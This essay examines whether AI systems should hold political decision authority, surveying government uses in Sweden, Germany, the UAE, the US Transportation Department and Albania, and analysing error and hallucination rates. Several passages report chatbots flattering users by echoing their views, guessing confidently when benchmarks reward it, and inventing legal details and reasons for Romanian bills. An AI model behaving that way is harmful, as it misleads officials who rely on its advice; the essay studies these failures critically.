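# Should AI systems make political decisions? The case from errors, inconsistency and misplaced trust

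## Advice, drafting and decision: what governments have handed to AI systems

Governments have used artificial intelligence for years in jobs that raise little question about who governs, such as translating documents or sorting public comments. Since about 2025, some have brought AI systems closer to policymaking. A prime minister has consulted a chatbot about policy choices, a cabinet has installed a panel of AI advisers, a transport department has planned to write safety regulations using AI, and another prime minister has named an AI "minister" for public tenders. Such chatbots and AI advisers run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce answers word by word.

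Whether AI systems should make political decisions is a question about decision authority, the power to make a public decision that takes effect without a person having to approve it. One argument against giving AI systems this power is that they make frequent errors, answer disputed questions inconsistently, and win trust by agreeing with the people who consult them. Critics of this argument reply that human politicians also make errors and that AI is improving fast. How much an error matters depends on what a government has handed over. A mistake in a briefing may do no harm if a minister reads it sceptically, but the same mistake becomes policy if it is in a decision that nobody reads.

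### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text it is given into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model, a very large mathematical function that its developers have tuned on text until it predicts well, then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If someone asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre, the model might give a 60% probability to "Yes" as the opening word and 30% to "No" (the figures are invented). The software picks one token at random, roughly in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Once "Yes" is in the text, the model will tend to continue with reasons in favour, but three times in ten the answer would open with "No"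 and continue with reasons against. Current models usually write out a long stretch of working before they answer, and many search the web along the way. Both steps make them more accurate, but the tokens in the working are also drawn at random.

Chance is only one reason why the same question can yield different answers. Operators can turn the randomness down, and a model will then mostly repeat itself when given the same prompt. But the probabilities depend on everything in the prompt, including the order of the options, the language, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions that the provider has added out of the user's sight. Providers also replace their models every few months. For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, a group based in Germany and Switzerland that studies automated systems, sent language models the kind of request that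 an official might write, and varied the context. In one case it changed only the politician whom the writer was addressing, from a Social Democrat to a Christian Democrat. The answer to which policy position the evidence "most strongly supports" reversed, although the prompt asked repeatedly for an evidence-based answer. The tests were small, and other swaps of the same sort changed nothing, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often.

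### Five degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a task or a power to another agent. The table lists five degrees of delegation, from least to most.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Answers when an official chooses to ask | Frame the question, judge the answer, decide |
| Standing adviser | Analyses every matter of a certain kind as a routine step | Weigh the analysis and decide |
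| Drafter | Writes the text of a rule or decision | Edit the text and adopt it |
| Default | Produces a decision that goes through unless an official overrules it | Approve each case, usually by leaving it alone |
| Decision authority | Makes decisions that take effect without anyone's approval | Set the terms beforehand, and perhaps review the results |

An AI adviser here means any system whose output informs a decision that a person or an elected body still makes. The important legal line falls just above the last row, because up to that point an official has to approve the outcome and can answer for it. In practice, a system's influence grows more gradually than this legal line implies. An official who receives a finished draft chooses what to change, which is a smaller task than choosing what to write. If officials approve every default without reading it, the system has something very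 close to decision authority, whatever the formal rules are. This is a serious possibility because people are often bad at checking a machine's work.

### Second opinions in Sweden, Germany and Britain

In 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, set off a public argument by disclosing that he used ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, for a "second opinion" on policy. In *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, Tavares (2025) objected that general-purpose chatbots sound convincing even when they are completely wrong, and that European leaders who rely on them grow dependent on American companies. Tavares runs a firm that offers AI policy analysis to governments, and so has a commercial interest in the view that a prime minister needs a purpose-built tool. The complaint that chatbots cannot cite or check anything is also dated, since current ones search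 the web and link to what they find, but the concern about dependence remains more relevant.

Kristersson delegated almost nothing, since he chose when to ask and made the decisions himself. Politicians also consult friends, donors and newspaper columns, and nobody expects those to be free of error. The problem is with treating a chatbot's answer as a second opinion. In medicine, a second opinion is valuable because another doctor examines the patient and reaches a view independently of the first. A chatbot's answer depends on the prompt, and a politician's prompt often contains the politician's own view, or enough hints for a model to infer it. Tavares quotes a Swedish columnist who complained that chatbots write what they think the user wants to read. When that happens, the politician may mistake a repetition of their own view for independent confirmation.

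This sort of use is also almost entirely hidden from the public. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude. He dictates loose thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks it over and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements can be true only if structuring his thoughts about digital policy is not part of his job as digital minister, which is hard to believe. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* did obtain seven prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. They were innocuous, asking for instance which podcasts he should appear on, why small firms were slow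 to adopt AI and what "digital inclusion" means. The British government then rejected wider requests of the same kind as "vexatious".

The public record shows a few harmless questions, but a great deal of use is undocumented, possibly including AlgorithmWatch's most alarming example. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced import tariffs whose rates looked bizarre for some very poor countries. Outside observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates, and found that several chatbots offered the same formula, along with warnings that it was crude, when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that the link is unprovable, and people and chatbots could both have picked up such a simple formula elsewhere. The example is weak evidence that the administration used a chatbot, but it illustrates that a government could take a policy from one without leaving any trace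 that would confirm it.

Officials below ministerial level use AI more openly and on a larger scale. Redbox, a British government tool for research and summaries, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. Switzerland has a similar tool called GovGPT, and the German states of Baden-Württemberg and Hamburg have built their own. When thousands of officials put similar questions to the same few models, their briefings may agree for that reason alone, and a minister could mistake the agreement for a consensus among staff who had reached their views independently.

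### The Cabinet advisers of the United Arab Emirates

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would also advise the boards of all federal entities and government companies, and would analyse their decisions in real time. Unlike the AI that Kristersson consults when he wants a second opinion, a standing adviser comments on everything the Cabinet considers.

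In September 2026 the Cabinet launched a larger scheme, which the Dubai Media Office described in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Thirty-two specialised AI advisers now assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of the subjects before the Cabinet. They compare each subject with practice abroad and with national priorities, and present recommendations drawn from "an approved set of inputs and sources". They also follow up on decisions around the clock. The government did not name the underlying model, publish accuracy figures or identify who approves the sources. Whoever approves them has considerable power over what the advisers can recommend.

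At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a system "to issue Cabinet decisions", which may go well beyond advice. The system would work "within a governed framework" and be "supported by agentic AI technologies and the Cabinet AI advisor". Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions on their own instead of only answering questions. The stated purpose was to keep work continuous and make decisions quickly.

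That wording could describe at least three arrangements. Ministers might decide as before, while software drafts the text, collects approvals and publishes the result. The system might instead prepare decisions that take effect between meetings unless a minister objects. Or it might decide some class of routine matters by itself. The phrase "supported by" suggests the first arrangement. But the emphasis on continuity, together with Sheikh Mohammed's remark that the government's decisions "are continuous", fits the other two at least as well, since a cabinet of people meets only now and then. Which arrangement applies depends on the "governed framework", which the government's announcement did not describe.

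An earlier announcement gives some reason to take the stronger readings seriously. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed set a target of moving half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, with the stated aim of "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* also reports that the government will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new system. Where ministers are supposed to overrule the system when necessary, this gives them a motive to let its proposals through.

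Most of the April target concerns services, where much of the decision-making applies settled rules to an application. Letting an AI system renew a licence is a smaller step than letting it set the rule on who may hold one. The services side of the programme has kept growing. On 25 November 2026 the government unveiled a platform called FedAI at a Cabinet meeting (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Two days later 17 partners joined its "government AI ecosystem" (The National, *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join*, 2026).

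### Drafting rules at the US Transportation Department

In December 2025 more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of how Gemini, Google's language model, could write federal regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reconstructed the plan from internal records and interviews with six staff members. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a rule and staff could do the rest. Such rules can take months or years to write, but Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later set a goal of 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. He estimated that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

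According to meeting notes, Zerzan told colleagues that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding that the department was "flooding the zone". He seems to have knowingly accepted lower quality in exchange for volume, whereas the case against delegation usually assumes that the people who delegate want correct answers and misjudge the machine.

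On paper, people keep every decision in this scheme. Officials edit the draft and sign it, the White House office reviews it, and American agencies generally have to publish a proposal and take public comments before a rule takes effect. But the model, rather than staff, works out the first draft. When the presenter typed in a topic suggested by the audience, Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one staff member recalled that it appeared to lack the text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the law itself. The presenter was relaxed about such errors and about fabricated material, expecting staff to catch them. One employee concluded that the job would become to "proofread this machine product".

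Another employee recalled that the presenter also called most of what goes into the preamble of a rule "word salad". That remark is more troubling than the missing text, which any lawyer would notice. A preamble sets out the agency's reasons, and American law requires agencies to base their rules on reasoned decision-making. If officials settle on a rule and a model then writes plausible reasons for it, the published reasons are not anyone's actual reasons for the rule. Proofreading doesn't help much, because the sentences may all be true. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that a tool can produce many words without producing a high-quality government decision. Dooling still thought the tools worth trying, with a lot of scepticism, and other researchers saw some use for them as closely supervised research assistants.

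The plan came when the department had fewer people to supervise the AI. Since President Trump returned to office, the department had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers. Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at its transit agency, predicted that people's role would eventually shrink to monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions". The department would then have moved from using AI for drafting to letting AI output stand by default, or further, without anyone having to announce the change.

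The scale of the plan is uncertain, because much of the account comes from employees who spoke anonymously and disliked it, and the department did not answer ProPublica's questions. Two technology officials in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one of them attributed it to marketing. But according to a staff member briefed on the matter, the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished when ProPublica wrote in early 2026.

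### Albania's AI minister

The Albanian government built Diella with Microsoft and launched it in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians obtain public documents. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that it handled about a million inquiries and documents there. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama promoted it to "minister". Albania has a long history of corruption in public spending, and Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". An AI minister that actually decided tenders would have full decision authority over large sums of public money.

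Diella was announced as Albania's AI minister, but the legal documents did not appoint it to the Cabinet. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not on the list of members when President Bajram Begaj approved the new Cabinet on 15 September. The decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, so Diella could not lawfully have held the post. Three days later the government played a three-minute speech by the avatar to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. A month after that, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions, and Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot".

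A year on, Diella's role in tenders was still a plan. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, and that the government had not yet fully explained how this would work. The government's Media and Information Agency reported in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* that Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, had given the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement.

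In November 2026, fourteen months after Diella was appointed minister, Rama told a peace forum in Paris that he aimed to run public procurement entirely with AI (24 Orë, *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*, 2026). About a week later, however, when he presented a new centralised purchasing system in Tirana, he stressed that technology would support every link in the process while humans would still make the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Diella's contribution was a video message introducing the reform (24 Orë, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). A second virtual assistant for procurement, named Gjoni, was due to join Diella soon, with the title of assistant rather than minister (Kokonozi, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026).

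The stronger lesson from Albania may concern the people behind the software. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, though as of August 2026 nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The affair was still in the news on Diella's first anniversary in September, when ABC Color published *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). An AI system does not take bribes, but people choose its data, write its instructions and can change both. A government that moves tenders from officials to software therefore moves the opportunity for corruption to whoever controls the software.

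### The case against delegation, in premises

None of these governments has confirmed that an AI system has the authority to make policy decisions. Rama's stated aim for procurement would give one that authority if he meant it literally, and the Emirati system for issuing Cabinet decisions may already come close.

1. AI systems err often enough to matter. Their error rate, meaning the share of their answers or claims that are wrong by a stated standard, is high enough to cause real harm when governments act on the output.
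2. Their answers to contested questions vary for irrelevant reasons. A contested question is a political one on which informed people disagree, wholly or partly because they hold different values, and the irrelevant reasons include the wording, the language and the time of asking.
3. Users overrate systems that agree with them. AI systems tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts do not warrant it, and users take the agreement for competence.
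4. Officials do not reliably catch the errors.
5. Human decision-makers are not clearly worse.

Therefore governments should not give AI systems decision authority over public policy.

The premises about errors and inconsistency concern faults in the AI systems themselves. The claim about flattery explains why governments might hand over power despite those faults. Officials who try out a system might think it is reliable partly because it tends to agree with them. The claim about checking is an objection to the Transportation Department presenter's proposal, in which a government grants a system wide powers and counts on its staff to step in when something goes wrong.

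The argument depends most on its comparison with people, which is also the easiest premise to attack. Every decision-maker makes errors, so an error rate alone is no reason to prefer a minister to a machine. The premise claims only that nobody has shown politicians to be clearly worse than AI systems. It therefore relies on an unstated rule that anyone who wants to transfer public power must show that the transfer would be an improvement. Someone who rejects that rule, perhaps because existing governments perform so badly that a gamble looks attractive, can accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

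All five premises are also claims about how particular systems and people perform, and the systems change every few months. The following sections test each premise against the evidence. They also discuss whether a system that passed all these tests would have any right to decide, which the argument does not address.

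## What counts as an error in policy advice and how often AI systems make one

The first premise of the case against delegation is that AI systems err often enough to matter. Testing this premise requires a standard of error, and policy advice can fail by several. Suppose a mayor asks an AI adviser whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The adviser recommends a charge and gives two pages of reasons.

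### Four kinds of error

The brief might contain a false statement, for instance that a charge in another city cut traffic by 40% when the real figure was 20%. It might omit something important, such as that hospital cleaners who finish work at 3 a.m. have no bus home and would have to pay the charge. It might make a wrong prediction, telling the mayor to expect a 20% fall in traffic when the actual fall is 5%. Or it might get all of this right and still weigh the city's aims badly, by treating a few minutes saved for each of many commuters as more important than a heavy cost to a few poor ones.

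False statements are the only errors that are easy to count, because checkers can compare each statement with the record and will usually agree. Political claims can still be hard to judge. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. The models had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checkers had chosen. They struggled, but where a model missed by only one label, two careful people might also have disagreed.

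Counting omissions takes judgement, because a checker must first decide what the brief should have contained. Journalists can do this reasonably well for news stories they know. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports on a BBC and European Broadcasting Union study of more than 3,000 chatbot answers, which found factual inaccuracies in 20% and a significant lack of context in 14%. A policy brief is harder to assess because it has to leave out nearly everything that someone might think relevant, and the mayor's opponents will say it left out the wrong things.

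Predictions are even harder to check. The city can compare the forecast with the traffic only after the charge has been in force for a while, and even then it has to estimate what would have happened without the charge. If the mayor rejects the idea, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. The organisations that supply most of the current figures on AI error test models' knowledge, perception and reporting, not their ability to predict the effects of a policy. This is a large gap, since predicting effects is much of what policy advice is for.

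A pure value question has no error rate. Suppose everyone agrees that the charge would save 100,000 drivers four minutes a day and cost 2,000 low-paid workers £60 a month. A checker still cannot look up whether the saving is worth the cost. Some philosophers hold that such questions have correct answers, but even if they are right, nobody has an answer key that both sides accept. An error rate for value questions would therefore measure only how often the system disagreed with the evaluator.

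Weighing can be checked once someone has fixed the values. If the council has resolved that no low-paid worker should lose more than £20 a month, a recommendation that breaks the limit is clearly wrong. But the council has then made the political part of the decision, and the adviser is only applying it. Published error rates for AI systems are therefore almost entirely rates of factual error, and advice that passes a fact-check can still fail in the other three ways.

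### Error rate and hallucination rate

When a model does not know a fact, it can guess or decline to answer. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. News reports often treat the two rates as the same, but they can differ greatly.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set out the arithmetic for a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. The test sorts each answer into one of four groups. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and an admission of not knowing counts as not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions in the correct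 group. To get the hallucination rate, the firm divides the number of incorrect answers by the number of questions in the three other groups together. It follows that:

*wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate*

If a system answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 500. That is 295 wrong answers, or 29.5% of all the questions. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it would give 20 wrong answers, or 2%. A minister who sees only the questions the system answers might care more about the share of those answers that are wrong. If no answers are partially correct, that share is 37% (295 of 795) at the higher hallucination rate and just under 4% (20 of 520) at the lower one.

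The hallucination rate can also rise while errors become rarer. A model that gets half the questions right and guesses wrong on 30% of the rest is wrong 15% of the time. If its successor gets 90% right and guesses wrong on 80% of the rest, it is wrong 8% of the time, though its hallucination rate has more than doubled. A high hallucination rate is still bad in an adviser, because officials can look up the answer when the system declines a question but have no sign that they need to check a confident wrong answer.

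Models guess partly because of how developers test them. CJR's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* (2025) summarises a paper in which OpenAI researchers argued that common performance tests reward guessing. If a test gives no marks for a blank answer and deducts none for a mistake, a guess can only help, so companies that tune their models to score well on such tests end up with models that guess.

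### Scores on hard factual questions in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give hallucination rates ranging from 4% to 59% for leading models. The last column of the table applies the formula above.

| Model | Answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
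| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | above 65% | 59% | below 21% |

Two of the accuracy figures are inferences. The firm gave Claude Opus 5.5 an overall score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a hallucination rate of 50%, the model must have answered about 65% of the questions correctly and about 17% wrongly. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have been more accurate than Opus 5.5. Of two other OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol had a hallucination rate of 55% and the older GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50%.

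The models from Anthropic and OpenAI thus give more correct answers than Google's but also make several times as many errors. Which is better for a government depends on how it handles questions the model doesn't fully answer. A ministry with a good research staff might prefer Argon, which left about half the questions without a full answer but was rarely wrong. A ministry where nobody will look anything up might be tempted by a model that nearly always has an answer, although wrong answers also do the most damage there.

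These percentages don't measure how often an AI adviser would be wrong in normal use. The current version of the test has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and the models answer each one once, without web search or any other tool. The questions are meant to be answerable only by an expert in the field. One asks for a 2020 decision of the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, on a fine point of contract law. An adviser with web access would find many of these answers, and most of what a minister asks is easier. But as Jackson and colleagues explain, the firm tells models to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. Few ministers would think to add that, so models may well guess more often in ordinary use.

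Models have improved quickly on this test. When the firm introduced it in November 2025, the best accuracy was 39%. One of the two models that reached it, OpenAI's GPT-5, had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about half of all the questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones, so the results are not exactly comparable. But the new questions alone are unlikely to explain a fall from about half to a fifth or less, especially as the firm removed easy ones.

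### Easy questions, asked more than once

A government also needs to know whether a system that can do a task will do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. The Google team wrote simple questions and kept those on which at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. It then arranged them in families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

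The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and across the variations, their average fell to 86%, ranging from about 80% to 92%. The same five scored 100% when they needed only one success in several tries, so they were able to solve the problems but didn't always do so. An official who sees a system get everything right in a trial therefore learns that it can do the task, but has weaker evidence that it will do so next time.

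Ministers rarely need help with tasks such as counting mugs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a system that reads and writes only text should do better than these figures suggest. The exam also makes the models look worse because it includes only questions that some model had already failed. Even so, the result is relevant to policy work, which includes reading charts and scanned documents and often repeats the same task in slightly different forms. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model here, at 92.4%, but had the highest hallucination rate in the table above, so how often a model errs depends heavily on the task.

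### Twelve thousand answers about the news

Questions about current affairs are closer to what politicians ask. *Introducing NewsBench*, published by the American evaluation firm Forum AI in May 2026, reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care, education and consumer matters. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

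Some of these errors would matter in a briefing. Gemini put the price rise for certain Arkansas health insurance plans at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Others were share prices off by a few dollars, and the headline figure counts both kinds equally. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports a higher error rate on breaking news (44%) than on "evergreen" prompts (26%). By subject, the rate was 27% for the economy, prices and tariffs, and 45% for Iran and war powers. A minister who consults a chatbot in a crisis is therefore likely to get its least reliable answers.

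The 30% is the share of answers with at least one error, and the share of individual claims that were wrong must be far lower. If each answer made 20 checkable claims (an invented number) and errors fell at random, an error rate of about 1.8% per claim would produce that 30%. Chatbots that write longer answers therefore have more chances to fail. Forum AI's most alarming figure includes other failures besides factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

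AI systems judged the answers that Forum AI describes as "expert-judged". Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains that the firm interviewed former Cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts at length about what makes a good answer, and turned what they said into criteria. It then adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. They still disagreed with it 14% of the time, which is more than ChatGPT's recorded error rate of 9%. If the judges wrongly flagged one sound answer in twenty, about half of ChatGPT's recorded errors would be false alarms. The judges may also have missed real errors, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 9%. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is too wide for the judges' mistakes to explain.

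Experts from Stanford and the University of Washington worked with Forum AI on the study. Forum AI's announcement named no funders, and because the company evaluates AI systems, it has an interest in findings that make evaluation look necessary. The models tested are also no longer the latest. OpenAI's was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer ones since.

The ranking of models in this study is hard to reconcile with the scores on hard factual questions. ChatGPT was by far the most accurate on the news, yet OpenAI's newest models guess more than their rivals when they have no web access. Gemini made nearly three times as many errors as ChatGPT on the news, yet Google's newest models guess least. The studies tested different versions, so some of the difference may reflect real change over a few months, but it is more likely that recalling facts, declining to guess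 and reading sources carefully are separate skills. Claude had the best sources of the four on average and still made a false claim in four out of ten answers. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI's warning that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried errors. A government cannot work out its adviser's error rate from a general ranking of models, and has to test the system on the questions it will face.

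### Invented reasons for Romanian bills

A small study from Romania comes closer to the daily work of a legislative adviser. Each Romanian bill has an official memorandum giving the reasons for it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six language models descriptions of the legal changes in 15 bills on labour law, criminal law and administrative procedure, without the memoranda. They asked each model to act as a Romanian legislative expert and write the most likely memorandum for each bill. Each model did this five times per bill, producing 450 texts in total. An AI judge then scored each text against the official one from 1 to 5 on how many of the official arguments it covered, how well its facts matched, and how close it was overall.

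| Model | Overall closeness | Arguments covered | Facts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 4.6 for closeness, well ahead of the three Llama models from Meta. The marks for covering arguments partly measure omission, a kind of error that most tests ignore. The better models did well there too, but they were weaker on details. Claude Haiku found the right types of argument but supported them with made-up article numbers, wrong dates and false references to institutions. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because a reader who sees the right structure and vocabulary has little reason to check further.

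Closeness also varied with the kind of bill. It was highest for bills that put European Union directives into Romanian law or amended procedures, which averaged 4.53 across all the models. A bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged only 3.93. The reasons for implementing a directive are much the same every time, and a model has seen many examples. The reasons for funding one religious institution in a given year may depend on a bargain or a local dispute that nobody wrote down. The models still gave plausible reasons for such bills, but they assembled them from general patterns, and the reasons did not match the official account.

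Inventing reasons is a serious fault in an adviser, but the study cannot show how common it is. It covered only fifteen bills, and Lucau and Voicu did not count invented reasons. Their task also encouraged invention, because a model that was told to write the most likely memorandum and knew nothing of the background had little choice but to guess. An adviser that could search parliamentary records or ask the bill's sponsor would have less need to guess. Most of the models were small or cheap even at the time of the test, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

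The AI judge is another weak point. Lucau and Voicu do not name the model or report having human experts check its marks. It never gave a mark below 3, which makes a score of 4.6 less impressive than it looks and the gap between 4.53 and 3.93 more substantial. It also tended to favour long texts, and the three top models wrote at least roughly twice as much as the others. It rated Claude Haiku and GPT-5-chat higher for overall closeness than for either arguments or facts, which suggests that fluent writing raised the overall mark.

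More seriously, the study treats the official memorandum as the right answer. A memorandum gives the reasons a bill's sponsors chose to publish, which may be incomplete or self-serving. An answer that pointed out a real flaw in a bill would have lost marks. The scores therefore measure how well a model can reproduce official justifications. That skill is useful for drafting, and the US Transportation Department's plan to have Gemini write the preambles of its rules calls for it. Its value for advising is doubtful, because a model that can write a convincing official reason for almost any bill can also write one for a bad bill.

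### Political judgement and the limits of benchmarks

Turobov (2025) objects in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, don't measure political judgement. They mostly measure narrow technical skills, and a high score in mathematics is no evidence that a system can handle conflicting interests or identify who will have the power to block a policy. Companies tune their models to score well on benchmarks, and ministers who read about record scores may conclude that the models are ready for politics. Turobov thinks newer benchmarks that cover fairness and ethics are also inadequate, because they are too simple to resemble a real policy dispute.

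Turobov illustrates this with Britain's compensation scheme for people infected by contaminated blood, many of whom had waited decades for redress. Turobov gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the background, the proposed rules and the criticisms of them, and asked it to evaluate the decision as a member of a high-level political committee. The model recommended rejecting the rules and sending them back for immediate revision, with timelines, criteria for deciding claims and a budget. Turobov calls this answer "outside the realm of sensible political decision-making" and criticizes it for treating a moral and human question as a procedural one.

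The example is weaker than the argument because it is a single answer from an old model, and Turobov does not say by what standard it was wrong. A reader most concerned about the victims' long wait will agree with Turobov, but one who fears that a badly designed scheme would fail the victims may side with the model. They disagree partly about values and partly in their predictions of which course would help more people sooner. Errors in values and predictions are the hardest to establish, for Turobov as much as for anyone else.

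General ability does not guarantee factual reliability. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with strong overall scores did badly on their test of knowledge, while an older model with modest scores did well. General ability is therefore probably a poor guide to political judgement too. Turobov proposes a purpose-built test with a common core on human rights and institutions, and optional parts for particular countries and cultures. But someone would have to decide which answers earn marks, and on contested questions that choice would be political.

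Without a good test, critics cannot cite a score showing that AI systems judge policy badly, nor can supporters cite one showing that they judge it well. This gap counts against giving AI systems decision authority if those who want to transfer public power must show that the transfer would be an improvement, but otherwise it favors neither side.

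## How small error rates add up across many decisions

An adviser that gets 99 claims in 100 right can still make many errors in government work, because a briefing paper makes many claims and a government reads many briefing papers. Suppose the mayor who is considering a charge for driving into the city centre receives a brief with 100 factual claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong.

### A hundred claims in one brief

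The chance that the brief contains at least one error is easiest to find by first working out the chance that it contains none. The first claim is right with probability 0.99. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the first two claims are both right with probability 0.99 × 0.99. All hundred are right with probability 0.99^100, which is about 37%. The other 63% is the chance of at least one error. For n claims, each wrong with probability p:

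*chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If an adviser had a tenth of the error rate, 0.1% per claim, the chance of at least one error in a brief would fall to 9.5%. Over ten such briefs, the chance would rise back to 63%.

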